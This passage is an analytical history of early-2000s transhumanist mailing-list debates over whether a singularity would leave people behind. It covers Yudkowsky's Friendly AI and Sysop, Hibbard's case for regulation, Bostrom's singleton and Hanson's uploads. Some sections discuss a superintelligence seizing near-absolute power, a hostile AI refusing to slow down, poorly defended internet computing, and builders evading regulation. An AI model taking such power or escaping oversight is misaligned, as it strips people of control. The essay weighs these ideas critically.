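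Samantha Atkins (2000) replied and disagreed with most of this. She thought that people tire of an unchanging self more than they tire of life, and that some mistake their present limits for who they are. She also did not accept that everyone must choose between endless change and standing still. She thought there might be any number of levels worth lingering at, and saw little use in an immortality spent rushing to incorporate the latest advance. If she was right, people who stop at some level may later move on.

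Atkins considered exploitation unlikely because an immortal would have little use for ordinary humans' labour, genes or "raw chemicals". That would remove one motive for mistreating people, but also a reason to treat them well, since workers have often won better conditions because employers needed them. Immortals with no use for human labour might still want the land people live on, which isn't on her list.

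Atkins's main reason for expecting help was compassion. She said she wouldn't call it growth to leave compassion behind. This is good evidence of what she would want to do, but she offered nothing to show that others in the same position would agree. She also asked whether the advanced should let people die if they refused to be saved, and pointed out that we don't let children accidentally kill themselves.

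People who kept refusing posed a harder problem. Atkins suggested that the advanced might treat the refusal as immaturity and, to some extent, do what was good for them. They could also leave them the Earth, or a similar place, to make their own destiny, or put them in a virtual reality where they could live out their choices, including "death", until they decided to do something different. Of these options, only leaving them the Earth clearly respects their refusal. People who learned that someone planned to improve them against their will, or to move them into a simulation, would have a strong reason to attack first, so even a compassionate plan could start the conflict that Tymes feared.

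Atkins also wanted to end poverty before the singularity. She meant "the starving homeless kind", not merely having less than others. She thought everyone should know that they would have their basic needs met and a reasonable amount more. Then, she wrote, nobody would have to worry much about an uprising.

Her proposal assumes that people rise up because they lack necessities. Benford had blamed envy and Tymes had blamed a gap in power, and both can grow even when everyone has enough to eat. Guaranteed food and housing might still reduce the danger by giving people more to lose. Atkins cited no country where such a guarantee had kept the peace or failed to keep it. The plan also needs years of preparation, which a fast transition might not allow.

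### Sandberg on growing differences

Later the same day, Sandberg called the division between those who go on and those who remain one of the main "Scary Arguments Against the Singularity". It was one of the objections that seemed to work best on the first-year students he had recently lectured on loosely related subjects. He knew of it from Stewart Brand's recent book *The Clock of the Long Now* and a recent essay by virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier.

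The book's chapter on the subject, the Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity*, reports that some enthusiasts had agreed on 2035 as the date of what they called the "techno-rapture". The name comes from a Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven while everyone else stays behind. Lanier was more explicit about inequality. In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, he observed that the wealthy and the rest still bleed alike, but doubted that they would be recognisable as the same species by the middle of the century. His only evidence was that wealth and poverty had both become more concentrated in America during the internet boom. A reprint, Lanier's *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"* (2001), dates the essay to September 2000, a month before the thread. A subscriber had already pasted it into a message headed *Lanier's losing his edge?* and invited the Extropians to criticise it.

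Sandberg expressed the worry mathematically, saying that exponential growth might imply exponential growth of differences. Those differences could be absolute or relative. If two groups both double their capability every ten years and one starts twice as capable, the absolute difference grows exponentially but the ratio stays at two. The ratio grows only if the leading group doubles faster.

In 1998 he had asked whether trade, published research and ordinary copying could keep such differences finite. A simple model gives part of the answer. Suppose the leaders' capability grows at a rate g₁ and the others' at a lower rate g₂, and the others also copy the leaders, which closes a fraction d of the gap each year. The ratio between the groups then settles at 1 + (g₁ − g₂)/d. If copying closes 5% of the gap a year, the leaders end up three times as capable when their growth rate is 10 percentage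 points higher, and 21 times as capable when it is 100 points higher. Copying keeps the ratio finite, but a faster transition makes it larger unless copying speeds up too.

By October 2000, Sandberg was more interested in people who wouldn't copy even if they could. He imagined a knowledge economy where no strong rules kept people in their class and rising depended only on will, ambition or ability. Some people would still stay at the bottom because they wrongly believed they couldn't rise, thought it would be too hard, or liked where they were. He argued that redistributing money or rights couldn't cure this. Society would have to raise people's ambition, perhaps by creating a more optimistic atmosphere, and even then some would not want to "rise to the heavens".

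This overlooks that people's ambitions partly reflect what they can afford. Someone who has watched a dozen neighbours try and fail has reason to expect to fail too, and money might change both their chances and that expectation. Sandberg also grouped ability with ambition, though nobody acquires an ability just by wanting it. He gave no example of a society that had removed the barriers and still had a gap in ambition that money couldn't close.

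However, he didn't regard everyone who stayed behind as a problem. Transhumanism as he understood it values diversity and has no single scale of progress, so people whose values led them to stay would be making a perfectly acceptable choice. Ethical posthumans would only want to make sure that the choice was rational and not the result of habit or false information, so they would offer an unbiased picture of what these people were missing.

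### Choosing what one cannot comprehend

Tymes answered that evening with a story from his job. He worked at an e-commerce firm with more than a hundred employees, many of whom knew little about its computer systems. Even a fraction of his knowledge would have helped them do their jobs better and made their stock options worth more. He offered to teach them, and some learned to write small programs that saved them time. Others stared, "uncomprehending", at the free time their colleagues had gained. He considered the incomplete singularity "a major exaggeration" of what he saw every day.

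We have only Tymes's side of the story, and the marketing department might have told it differently. But it is the only real case in the thread, and a fairly clear example of refusal, since the lessons were free and the pupils had a financial interest in taking them. It does not support Tymes's historical claim, because he reports incomprehension but no hostility. The gap between a programmer and a marketer is also small.

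He then raised a difficulty for Sandberg's rational choice. People who can't understand the way forward will inevitably have mistaken ideas about it, even if they are given an unbiased picture. If everyone who stays behind also fails to understand what lies ahead, nobody can rule out that this is why they stay.

People who choose to upgrade also don't understand the result before their first upgrade. If that ignorance makes a refusal invalid, it makes an acceptance invalid too, and nobody could rationally choose either way.

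Sandberg replied on 13 October that the singularity makes things unknowable only for people who stand too far away from it. Those who approach it will find that the horizon keeps receding. He also distinguished several kinds of ignorance. Some people have their facts wrong, and others have never had the chance to ask questions. People who force everything they hear to fit their preconceptions are harder to reach, and those whose values determine which sources they will listen to are harder still. He admitted that it was difficult to say where education ends and coercion begins.

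The receding horizon suggests a way out of Tymes's problem, especially if combined with Atkins's many levels. A person could take a small step, find out what it was like and then decide about the next one, preferably while still able to go back. Each decision would be reasonably well informed, even if nobody understood the whole path. But this takes time, and Sandberg noted that the horizon is very near close to a singularity. If a new level appears every week, a cautious person will still be thinking about the first when the leaders reach the tenth.

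### Refusal, lack of means and lack of time

The debaters discussed people who would miss the singularity for different reasons. Tymes's relatives didn't want what he was offering. Atkins was thinking of the poor, who might want it but couldn't pay for it. Others could want it and be able to pay, but still fall behind because learning, surgery or the delivery of equipment takes time. The debaters rarely separated these three reasons, though the speed of a transition affects each differently.

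Refusal depends only a little on the speed of the transition. People who object to immortality on principle will object however quickly it arrives. But many people refuse at first and change their minds after seeing how their neighbours get on. A slow transition gives them time to do so, while a fast one may make a refusal based on passing doubt permanent.

Some people already lack means before any transition begins. In 1998 Sandberg pointed out that researchers in many poorer countries couldn't afford the important journals. Western journals also seldom accepted their papers, because these researchers had few cited publications. Money isn't always the main obstacle. In the same discussion, Damien Sullivan argued in a post included by Finney and colleagues that the West made goods other countries couldn't produce even when they understood how. He attributed the difference to mass literacy,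 reliable contracts and secure property. A fast transition doesn't cause these problems, and could relieve them if it made everything cheaper.

Sandberg's other example was the mobile phone, which Swedes nicknamed the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when almost all owners were rich. By 1998 a sizeable share of the population had one, and owning one was no longer a sign of status. The late buyers caught up because the early buyers had nothing much better by then. If the early buyers had used their phones to invent something a thousand times more powerful, cheap phones would have done little to help the late buyers catch up.

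Lack of time, by contrast, depends directly on the speed of the transition. Suppose it takes two years to train and equip a willing person to the level the leaders had at the start. If the leaders' capability doubles every ten years, they will be about 15% ahead of the newcomer by then. If it doubles every two years, they will be twice as capable, and if it doubles every month, about 17 million times as capable. In the last case the gap is larger than any in human history, even though the newcomer has done nothing wrong and nobody has refused to help.

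People who lack time need help to arrive faster or the leaders to slow down, and the usual remedies do neither. Atkins's guarantee of basic needs would help people who lack means, and the education Sandberg proposed would help those who refuse out of ignorance. How much faster help could arrive depends on factories, energy and distribution.

The reasons people are left behind also affect the risk of aggression. Tymes worried about people who refuse, but the history he appealed to is mostly about people who were shut out, since most rebels against an elite had never been offered a place in it. The envy Benford mentioned is also easier to imagine in people who wanted to go and couldn't. Those who refused might fight out of fear, particularly if they had heard Atkins's suggestions, but they would have much less reason to if the advanced credibly promised to leave them alone. A fast transition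 would leave behind more people who wanted to take part but ran out of time, and they would have the clearest grievance.

### Moravec's rocket

*The Extropian Creed* quotes a 1993 exchange in which the writer Mark Dery asked Moravec about the social and economic effects of the robots Moravec predicted. Moravec called these effects "largely irrelevant", because robots would leave people behind as a rocket drops its second stage. He said that unhappy lives and horrible deaths had always been part of life on Earth, and that what matters in the long run is "what's left over". He asked whether it matters to us now that the dinosaurs are extinct. When Dery objected that he wouldn't equate failed reptiles with people on the lowest rungs of society, Moravec replied that he would.

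His view is close to the one Tymes rejected, in which the rest of humanity is a broken eggshell. Atkins would have objected that it leaves out compassion, and Sandberg that it assumes a single line of progress, on which those who stay behind are failures. The dinosaurs are at least a historical case, unlike most of what appears in the thread. Their extinction shows that a dominant group of animals can disappear and that later animals may not miss it. But we can't learn from fossils whether the disappearance mattered to the dinosaurs, or whether it should have mattered to anyone who could have prevented it.

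Goertzel, who wrote the essay in September 2000, accepted that Moravec had been playing devil's advocate. He was more troubled by how little the Extropians wrote about the benefits that were supposed to trickle down to everyone else, which made him wonder how seriously they took the idea. The thread that began a month later is a partial answer, since Atkins and Sandberg clearly took the people left behind seriously, though neither described how the benefits would reach them.

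Moravec's other statements were milder. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Blair asked about his "pension plan" for workers replaced by robots, and Moravec said he saw "an incremental development". Vinge mentioned in 1998 that Moravec also had a slow scenario in which old-style humans keep the Earth while ruthless competition goes on everywhere else. This resembles Atkins's idea of leaving the planet to those who refuse. Moravec's current views are harder to determine. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) describes him as publicly silent for almost two decades, though by April 2026 he had agreed to an interview with another journalist.

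The rocket comparison has a practical flaw as well as a moral one. Unlike a spent rocket stage, people can interfere with the machines that are about to leave them behind, and they may know it is coming. Even someone who doesn't care about their welfare has to consider what those people might do while they still run the power stations.

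## Would the first superintelligence help everyone? The SL4 position and its critics

Most people in the 1998 and 2000 exchanges assumed that the leaders of a fast transition would be human, or would have started out human, with enemies and with friends and property to protect. Yudkowsky and others on SL4 hoped instead that the first superintelligence would be a machine that cared about every human equally. No person or group would then hold the lead, and a fast transition could prevent the inequality that others expected it to cause.

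### The scientist and the goat herder

In May 2001, subscribers to the Extropians list argued about whether a fast or a slow transition would be more equal. On 24 May, Anne Marie Tobias compared society to an object falling into a black hole, which tidal forces stretch until it tears into strings. She wrote that scientists would augment themselves first, then businessmen, American dirt farmers, Nairobi slum dwellers and finally Tibetan goat herders, and that the technology would amplify the differences between them.

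Forty-one minutes later, Yudkowsky wrote in the same thread that he expected the last tribes of hunter-gatherers to "join the transhuman club the same day I do". He thought a benevolent superintelligence would use nanotechnology to build things atom by atom and would disregard who had money. He associated slow change with expensive brain implants, and fast change with the "Introdus" in Greg Egan's fiction, a mass migration of humanity into computers.

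The inequality Tobias describes comes from the delay between the first user's access and the last user's. If everyone started on the same day, there would be no gap, however fast capability grew. Yudkowsky's answer therefore works only if help can spread about as fast as capability grows, and that depends on machinery as well as goodwill.

Yudkowsky (2000) had already given a more general reason for expecting equal treatment in *The Singularitarian Principles*, where he called it "anthropomorphic" to imagine an event that happens to some humans and misses others. He argued that a force could sort people this way only if it were about as strong as the differences between them, and he expected forces many orders of magnitude stronger. He compared them to a tidal wave crossing a pond and to a billionaire buying a pair of shoes. But these comparisons show only that a superintelligence would be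 able to include everyone. A billionaire could buy shoes for a whole town but usually doesn't, so equal treatment would have to come from the machine's goals.

### Power without an owner

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean a machine with suitably benevolent goals. In a message of 29 May 2001, he quoted his own *Creating Friendly AI*, which said that the first self-modifying AI to surpass humans would improve itself so quickly that it could gain nearly absolute physical power, whether or not anyone wanted this. He hoped to build a "Transition Guide", which would develop nanotechnology safely and guide humanity through the transition to whatever came afterwards.

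To many readers this sounded like a dictatorship. Yudkowsky replied that they were confusing having absolute physical power with exercising absolute social power. He argued that humans evolved a tendency to abuse power, so the only practical way to protect people's freedom is to make sure no human can interfere with them. In his view, this is why we consider it wrong to acquire too much power, and the reason doesn't apply to a machine without that tendency. One possible outcome was what he called the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator who runs a computer network. The Sysop would control the physical world but would use that control mainly to stop people from harming each other.

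This addresses the fear of a greedy or vindictive machine. But people also limit their rulers' power because rulers make mistakes, and a ruler with no ambition can still misunderstand what people want.

Yudkowsky took human mistakes very seriously. In September 2000, Alex Future Bokov had proposed an "EarthWeb", a network for making collective decisions through markets and reputations. Bokov thought it would be easier to achieve than a superintelligence and friendly to human goals by definition. He asked why a human consensus couldn't direct the same nanotechnology that Yudkowsky wanted to entrust to an AI. Yudkowsky answered on 19 September that this was too much power for any group of humans, "even (or especially) an entire planetary group". He said even benevolent people, himself included, weren't intelligent enough for it. He predicted that the first versions of the EarthWeb would lead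 to six billion people shouting their prejudices. He also thought any control system designed by unenhanced humans would be easy to break.

If people are too fallible to use such power, they may also be too fallible to choose the goals of a machine that will use it. Yudkowsky agreed that humanity would have to rely on human intelligence until the singularity, because it had nothing else. His proposal leaves people fewer decisions to make, but each one matters enormously.

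The plan can prevent inequality only if the programmers can give the machine benevolent goals that survive as it rewrites itself, and only if they don't favor themselves, their friends or their country when setting those goals. The machine must also be able to act before frightened people or governments can intervene.

Each of these conditions could fail. A machine with the wrong goals might harm everyone equally. If the builders favoured themselves, a fast transition would give one faction the largest lead in history, which is what Tymes and the others feared. If the machine had good goals but could only act slowly, people would live through the dangerous interval without knowing whether to trust it.

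### Whether the goals would last

Leitl (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, thought that Yudkowsky's solution would only replace death from many small harms with death from a single powerful entity. He asked how anyone could predict how the AI's core would grow as its complexity exploded, and guarantee that it would stay within its constraints. Yudkowsky replied the same day, 18 September, that he didn't propose to predict it and that common-sense arguments were enough. He wrote that either the core was friendly, or it wasn't, or he had failed to understand what was going on, and that all else being equal, it should be friendly.

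These three possibilities cover everything that could happen, so listing them doesn't show which is likely. The argument depends on "all else being equal", and Leitl argued that repeated self-modification might not leave all else equal. Another subscriber similarly objected that people know only what goes into an AI at the beginning, not how chaotic the process that follows will be.

In the debate of October 2000, Samantha Atkins had expected the advanced to be compassionate, but she was more doubtful about machines. On 28 May 2001 she wrote that the fast path assumed a lot of "friggin magic", because people would have to create a superintelligence and make sure that it had or developed wisdom and friendliness. She thought the consequences of a miscalculation would be "completely catastrophic". Yudkowsky denied that the fast path assumed this. He said it was only the prediction that an AI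 above a certain threshold would soon become superintelligent, whereas on the slow path a human-level AI would stay at about the same level for fifty years.

He was right that speed and benevolence are separate matters. But this strengthens Atkins's objection, because a machine with bad goals would improve just as quickly as one with good goals. The *Principles* mentions that he was once sure a superintelligent mind would also be super-ethical, and that the invention of Friendly AI had made things more complicated. Designers would not need to build ethics into a machine if intelligence alone made it ethical.

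The *Principles* also shows that impartial treatment isn't the same as good treatment. Its principle of Globalism requires people who work for the singularity to share whatever fate they expect for the rest of humanity. They may believe that superintelligence will exterminate humanity, provided they believe it will exterminate them too. Yudkowsky wrote that all of humanity might share even this kind of singularity as a goal, since dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age. Extinction would leave no gap between the builders and everyone else, but few people worried about inequality would accept it as a solution.

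### Builders who do not favour themselves

Globalism was Yudkowsky's main safeguard against selfish builders. In the *Principles*, someone who wants to be the first upload and leave everyone else behind isn't a "Singularitarian", his word for a person who works to bring about the singularity, just as someone who wants liberty only for himself isn't a libertarian. People could be in it "for the godhood" as long as they believed it was available to everyone. Anyone who thought the first group to develop AI would control the universe had to be willing to let a fellow Singularitarian develop it.

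Willingness to let a fellow Singularitarian go first is a useful test of sincerity, because a person who only wants to win will fail it. But fellow Singularitarians belong to the same small movement, so a stricter test would be whether they would let a government or a rival company go first, or let outsiders inspect their work. A definition of "Singularitarian" also can't stop someone who doesn't use the label from building an AI.

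Meanwhile, fewer people could check the builders. When Yudkowsky first wrote *The Plan to Singularity*, he wanted volunteers to develop the core of the AI in the open, with a whole industry contributing to it. According to a later note, the Singularity Institute had no plans to use an open-source method, and a private research team would design the AI. Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he had abandoned the industry strategy because it could go wrong in too many ways. A small team may make fewer compromises, but outsiders have to trust it more, which makes it harder for them to believe that the machine's lead will belong to nobody.

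### The madhouse

In the preface to the *Principles*, Yudkowsky describes how he feared the years before the singularity might go. Every personal computer has its own AI, and programmers openly discuss how to start the transition. If the transition then happens in public and "isn't over in milliseconds", the result will be a madhouse, because everyone who takes the singularity seriously will try to affect it. This is close to the danger in claim 2, except that both the singularity's supporters and the people it might leave behind cause trouble.

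In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had therefore hoped for a "rapid, quiet Transcendence". On the safest path, politicians wouldn't interfere, television wouldn't turn the singularity into a fad, and people hostile to technology would be worrying about something else. He admitted that this probably wasn't possible because too many people would hear about it, and concluded that the ethics of leaving out "the average guy" was somewhat moot. He also wanted supporters to oppose regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed, and suggested that the project might have to move to Australia or even China.

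He was also in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology to lead to a short global war. He set 2010 as the target for finishing the AI before this could happen, and considered 2005 a better date. In his view, a slow transition would leave humanity exposed to other people's weapons for longer.

By May 2001 he had a fuller case against slowing down on purpose. He thought the main benefit would be more time for programmers to spend with a nearly human AI, which a good design shouldn't need. The programmers probably couldn't keep such an AI secret, so they would have to endure a public panic. A hostile AI would refuse to slow down, so the precaution would fail in the case it was meant for. And if every friendly AI agreed to wait, somebody would eventually build one that wouldn't wait.

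The last two points are strong objections to a voluntary delay that begins after the AI can resist, but weaker objections to going slowly earlier, while people can still switch it off. The time he was willing to give up would also be the best chance for people outside the project to find out whether the goals had worked.

Atkins replied that it would probably be much less cataclysmic if the full singularity didn't arrive within a decade or two. Brian Atkins, a director of the Singularity Institute, answered on 29 May that the catastrophe was already happening. About 150,000 people were dying every day, and he thought sparing the survivors a shock would not justify ten more years of those deaths.

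At that rate, about 550 million people would die during a ten-year delay. Suppose there are six billion people at the start, success would end all deaths at once, and failure would kill everyone. The delay would then save lives on balance if it raised the chance of success by slightly more than a tenth, for example from 50% to a little over 55%. This calculation counts only people already alive. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a longer delay for a smaller gain in safety.

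Supporters of the fast path disagreed about how quickly a machine could act. When Spike Jones asked whether the computers of 2001 were enough for a fast transition, Yudkowsky replied on 25 May that the internet already had enough computing power, which some of his acquaintances preferred to call "poorly defended". But Gordon Worley wrote in *Singularitarian FAQ* that a hard takeoff wasn't feasible in the near future because nanotechnology wasn't advanced enough. If Worley was right, a superintelligent program might exist for years before it could do much for a goat herder, and people would have plenty of time to panic.

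Worley also advised frightened readers to help make the project safe rather than block it. They could then go on living much as they already did while others transcended. This is a kinder offer to people who refuse than some that Atkins had considered in 2000. But although they could stay out of the singularity, they would have no say in whether it happened around them.

### Help from a leader who needs company

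Brent Allsop thought that even a leading AI that nobody had designed to be benevolent would help people. On 30 July 2001 he told the Extropians that he found it absurd that a single AI could get far beyond everyone else's horizon before it became "friendly enough and easy enough" for it to pull the others up. He argued that nobody can progress faster than they can perceive and comprehend what comes next, and that each advance requires more people to help with the next one. Because the leader would need the others, it would raise them close to its own level.

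Allsop's argument depends on self-interest, which is often easier to predict than compassion. It also resembles Sandberg's 1998 point that no single expert can master every field a superintelligence would need. But an AI that needs more minds could copy itself instead of relying on humans, and each copy would be fully trained and share its goals. Allsop called it "a simple logical fact" that nobody could get far ahead without everyone's help, but he didn't explain why copies couldn't provide that help.

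Even a leader who did need humans might help only the useful ones. Tobias's scientist would then have a good chance of being helped, but the leader might never need the goat herder.

### Hibbard's case for regulation

On 26 May 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued on SL4 that the public should supervise the builders of superintelligence. His long message included answers to nine objections. He began with a distinction that Goertzel had drawn three days earlier. In a soft takeoff there is time for safeguards such as government regulation and careful peer review, while in a hard takeoff there may not be. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he didn't find very reassuring.

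Hibbard expected a long soft takeoff followed by a sudden rise. He thought intelligent machines might be decades away because nobody was making real progress on the grounding problem, the problem of connecting a machine's words to experience. For example, a machine can't reason intelligently about horses unless it links the word "horse" to what horses look, sound and feel like. After the first intelligent machines, he expected further years or decades of technical problems and learning. Humans need decades of experience to develop good judgement, and he suspected that a superintelligence might need even more.

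Hibbard saw three choices for public policy. Governments could prohibit AI, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed, but Hibbard thought this technically impossible and politically unlikely because people would want the benefits. Governments could also leave AI unregulated, which he described as the position of the Singularity Institute and most members of SL4, or they could regulate it. Without regulation, he warned, wealthy institutions would have motives to build unsafe machines, and even well-meaning ones might compromise safety for mildly selfish reasons.

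This directly challenges the assumption that builders won't favour themselves. A team can skip a test without planning to rule the world, and a founder who sincerely accepts Globalism may still want to finish before a rival does. Hibbard wanted to require designers to convince inspectors that their machines were safe. When people objected that government employees wouldn't understand the designs, he pointed to those who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

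Others objected that regulation would hold back the projects that cooperated and let an outlaw win. Hibbard answered that outlaws would have to hide their computers, staff and network access, while a government project could have enormous resources. To suggest the possible scale, he listed figures including the American defence budget, then about $0.4 trillion. His answer is plausible as long as building a superintelligence takes resources too large to hide. If Yudkowsky was right that a small team with the right program could succeed, inspectors would have much less to look for.

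Both men expected the public to react once machines began to seem intelligent. Yudkowsky called this reaction a panic and wanted the transition to be over before the panic could do any harm. Hibbard thought it would create the political pressure that would make safety rules possible. He admitted that regulation would come too late if the transition happened very quickly, so his case depends partly on his forecast of slow progress. He estimated the probability that unregulated AI would be unsafe as "close to 1.0", but gave no calculation.

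Hibbard didn't want to regulate until a project had a real breakthrough. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to start sooner. It argues that an aligned superintelligence, one with the goals its designers intended, could solve some problems but would arrive too late for others. Agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion begins, because afterwards events will move much faster than human institutions. This is also a problem for Yudkowsky's plan, which leaves the sharing of power to the machine.

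Hibbard proposed rewarding the machine for human happiness, which it would learn to recognise from faces, voices and body language. One problem is that a machine rewarded for smiling faces would be rewarded for producing smiles by any means available. But Hibbard also raised a difficulty that many supporters of an impartial machine overlooked. He wrote that no behaviour gives everyone what they want, so every set of values, "even universal altruism", creates winners and losers. If two groups want the same valley, the machine has to decide between them or find a compromise, and the rule it uses will reflect somebody's choice. People would therefore have good reason to fight over the rule, even if the machine's lead belonged to nobody.

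### Hughes and the politics of the first users

In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, the sociologist James Hughes (2001) argued that the transhumanist movement had grown out of white, male, affluent American internet culture and had inherited its libertarian politics. Among other evidence, he cited a poll of Extropians from February and March 2002, in which 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists and more than 80% were male. He thought libertarian transhumanists had little interest in solidarity between "posthumans" and "normals". He wanted transhumanists to support democratic institutions and use government to make new technologies fair and effective as well as safe.

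Hughes thought the singularity appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it required no collective action. He expected it to elevate "the techno-savvy elite while most likely wiping out everybody else". On this view, a fast transition would be worst for equality, because only people who already had the technology would be ready for it.

Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the essay on the Extropians list on 6 January 2002. He said that the claim about the elite contradicted the Singularity Institute's publications, the *Principles*, the discussions on SL4 and the reasons most participants gave for taking part. He added that people who spoke only of saving themselves were very rare and that the community soon marginalised them. On collective action, he asked what Hughes thought the institute was doing, "knitting sweaters?" He also complained that Hughes had explained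 belief in the singularity as a religious impulse without first addressing the technical arguments for it.

Hughes seems to have revised his text in response to the last point. The version Yudkowsky quoted traced the idea to a "transcultural millenarian impulse", meaning an old and widespread hope for the end of the world and a new beginning. In version 2.0, dated March 2002, Hughes instead wrote that belief in the singularity was unique among such movements in being grounded in rational argument about measurable trends. He used the religious parallel to explain part of its popularity. But he kept the sentence about the elite.

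Yudkowsky and Hughes were partly addressing different questions. Yudkowsky's evidence shows that most of his colleagues wanted to help everyone, but Hughes was predicting what would happen, and a sincere plan to help everyone can still end up benefiting only a few. However, Hughes didn't explain how the singularity would wipe out everybody else, and quoting Moravec's rocket again doesn't explain it.

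Yudkowsky's joke about sweaters misses what Hughes meant by collective action. The institute was a group of people acting together, but the public had no part in its decisions. *The Plan to Singularity* expresses hope for a quiet transition and a willingness to evade regulation, which supports Hughes's complaint better than anything Moravec said. But democratic control would also leave people out, because the governments most likely to control a superintelligence answer to their own voters, and the slum dweller in Nairobi can't vote in American elections. A machine that really cared equally about everyone would treat her better than a government that put its own citizens first.

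### Bostrom's objection to an even race

Hibbard preferred a slow transition because it would leave time for the public to act. Vinge had also thought it safer, and the LessWrong wiki article *AI takeoff* reports that he and Moravec also considered it easier to engineer. Nick Bostrom, however, saw a danger that would remain even if no group ever got ahead. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he described how competition among many powers could gradually eliminate everything that makes life worth living.

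In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads make many copies of themselves and learn to buy mental abilities from each other. An upload might stop doing its own arithmetic, then hire a language module to express its thoughts, and finally pay an executive module to make its decisions. More efficient competitors drive out the uploads that keep doing these things themselves. The survivors might be enormously productive but have no conscious experience, and Bostrom pointed out that their society would be rich but, in a sense, uninhabited. In his other scenario the workers remain conscious, but friendship, art and play have disappeared because none of them helps anyone compete.

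This could happen without anyone attacking anyone. Suppose that people who still make time for leisure own 99% of the world's wealth, and that their share shrinks relative to everyone else's by 1% a year. The others catch up after about 460 years. If competition among fast-running uploads speeds the decline to 1% a day, they catch up in fifteen months. Bostrom noted that uploads could double their numbers in days or less, so even spectacular economic growth couldn't keep average incomes above subsistence. A welfare programme that guaranteed every new copy an income would soon go bankrupt.

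He claimed only that we have no strong reason to be confident that this won't happen. His argument also requires some people to choose efficiency over the things we value, and a possible example soon appeared on SL4. In a message of 1 October 2004, Michael Wilson quotes Sebastian Hagen as saying that an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he would choose after uploading. Wilson was appalled, but he couldn't rule out that people like Hagen would exist, and a few could be enough if they made many copies of themselves.

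Bostrom considered banning such minds, but thought that a ban strict enough to work would probably create a static society in which nobody could experiment. He preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that kept what we value. A single country couldn't do this for long, because rivals without the tax would outgrow it. He concluded that if competition does lead in this direction, the only remedy is a singleton, a world order with a single top decision-maker that no rival can challenge.

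The Sysop would be a singleton, and Wilson connected the two ideas. Other examples of singletons in Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and even a self-enforcing universal moral code. His argument therefore supports neither Yudkowsky nor Hughes on who should be in charge. Both an impartial machine and an elected world government could, in principle, tax the outsourcers.

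Bostrom also argued that a state, an elite group or one person might gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous amounts of resources. The winner might then become a singleton. He suggested that a singleton created beforehand could distribute the benefits more fairly, but he also described the danger of a bad one. When a state goes wrong today, people can leave, other states can overtake it or intervene, and better ideas can reach it from abroad. None of these remedies would exist under a bad singleton, and future surveillance might make it permanent.

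If Bostrom is right about competition, a race isn't safe merely because the competitors stay level. A slow transition may still be preferable because it would give people time to agree on common rules, though the time would help only if the competitors used it to cooperate. A very fast transition might establish a singleton before anyone had agreed to it.

A more recent forum post, *nice ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, applies similar reasoning to a gradual rise of AI. It argues, with limited confidence, that events would move hundreds or thousands of times faster than human decisions, and that most people alive today would probably find the result quite sad within their natural lifespans. The post is addressed to people who imagine that a slow takeoff with many competing powers would let them avoid the hard problem of giving the machines the right goals.

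## Do the first adopters keep their lead? Robin Hanson and his critics

Bostrom's account of competing uploads repeatedly cites Hanson's earlier essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994). In it, Hanson asked what would happen if researchers learned to copy a human brain into a computer before anyone could write an intelligent program from scratch. The copies in his scenario are much cheaper than their originals but no cleverer, and he thought the lower cost alone would overturn the labour market.

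### Cheap copies and falling wages

A programmer can move software to a new computer without understanding how it works, and Hanson thought researchers might be able to move a brain to a computer in the same way. They would need a good model of each small part, such as a synapse or a cell, and a record of how the parts connect. Once one upload existed, more could follow as fast as factories built computers to run them, because a copy would not have to grow up or be trained.

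Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is offered the money to make a copy of herself. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living, and she may agree even if the copy has to borrow the price of its own hardware. As long as wages stay above the minimum she would accept for a copy, another copy is worth making. Wages for contract lawyers therefore fall to near the lowest wage that any competent upload lawyer will accept, and by then a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of the lawyer who accepts it. Even if most uploads find the idea repulsive, a few willing ones are enough to fill the market.

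Meanwhile, total wealth rises, and the gains go to whoever owns shares, land or the loans that uploads are paying off. Suppose a woman's wealth today is 100, with 80 in future wages and 20 in savings. If wages fall by nine tenths and savings grow fivefold, she ends up with 108. Her neighbour, who has 95 in future wages and 5 in savings, ends up with 34.5. Hanson advised people to spread their assets beforehand, for example by trading part of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. He expected some people to neglect this and later demand that politicians fix their mistake. He thought politicians should then tax uploads and compensate the losers rather than ban uploading.

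Shares protect their owners only if they remain a claim on whatever becomes valuable. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) raises a historical objection. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital mostly meant farmland, and landowners' control weakened when industry changed what counted as capital. Owning farms in ten counties would have made a landowner in 1750 well diversified by the standards of his time, but it would not have protected him from this change.

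Hanson also argued that delay would make the transition less equal. Early uploads would have more experience, lower costs and a record that employers could check. If scanning a brain was expensive and copying an upload was cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job. A political delay wouldn't stop computers from improving, so the longer it lasted, the more copies the first uploads could afford to run when it ended. He concluded that people who wanted an equal transition should try to bring it forward. He also thought a delayed transition would be more sudden, with a greater risk of military and social instability.

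This is an argument for starting early, which in Hanson's scenario also means a slower transition. The argument holds when everything except one missing piece improves during the delay, as in Clemmensen's analogy of a supercooled liquid. Hanson noted that delaying nanotechnology would probably have the opposite effect, because ordinary manufacturing would catch up.

### Whom to tax

In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson came across the passage in March 2006, and the two argued about it for weeks on the World Transhumanist Association's email list. Hanson protested that Hughes had read his forecast as a wish. He explained that economists usually start with a lightly regulated case because it is the simplest, then work out what each regulation would change.

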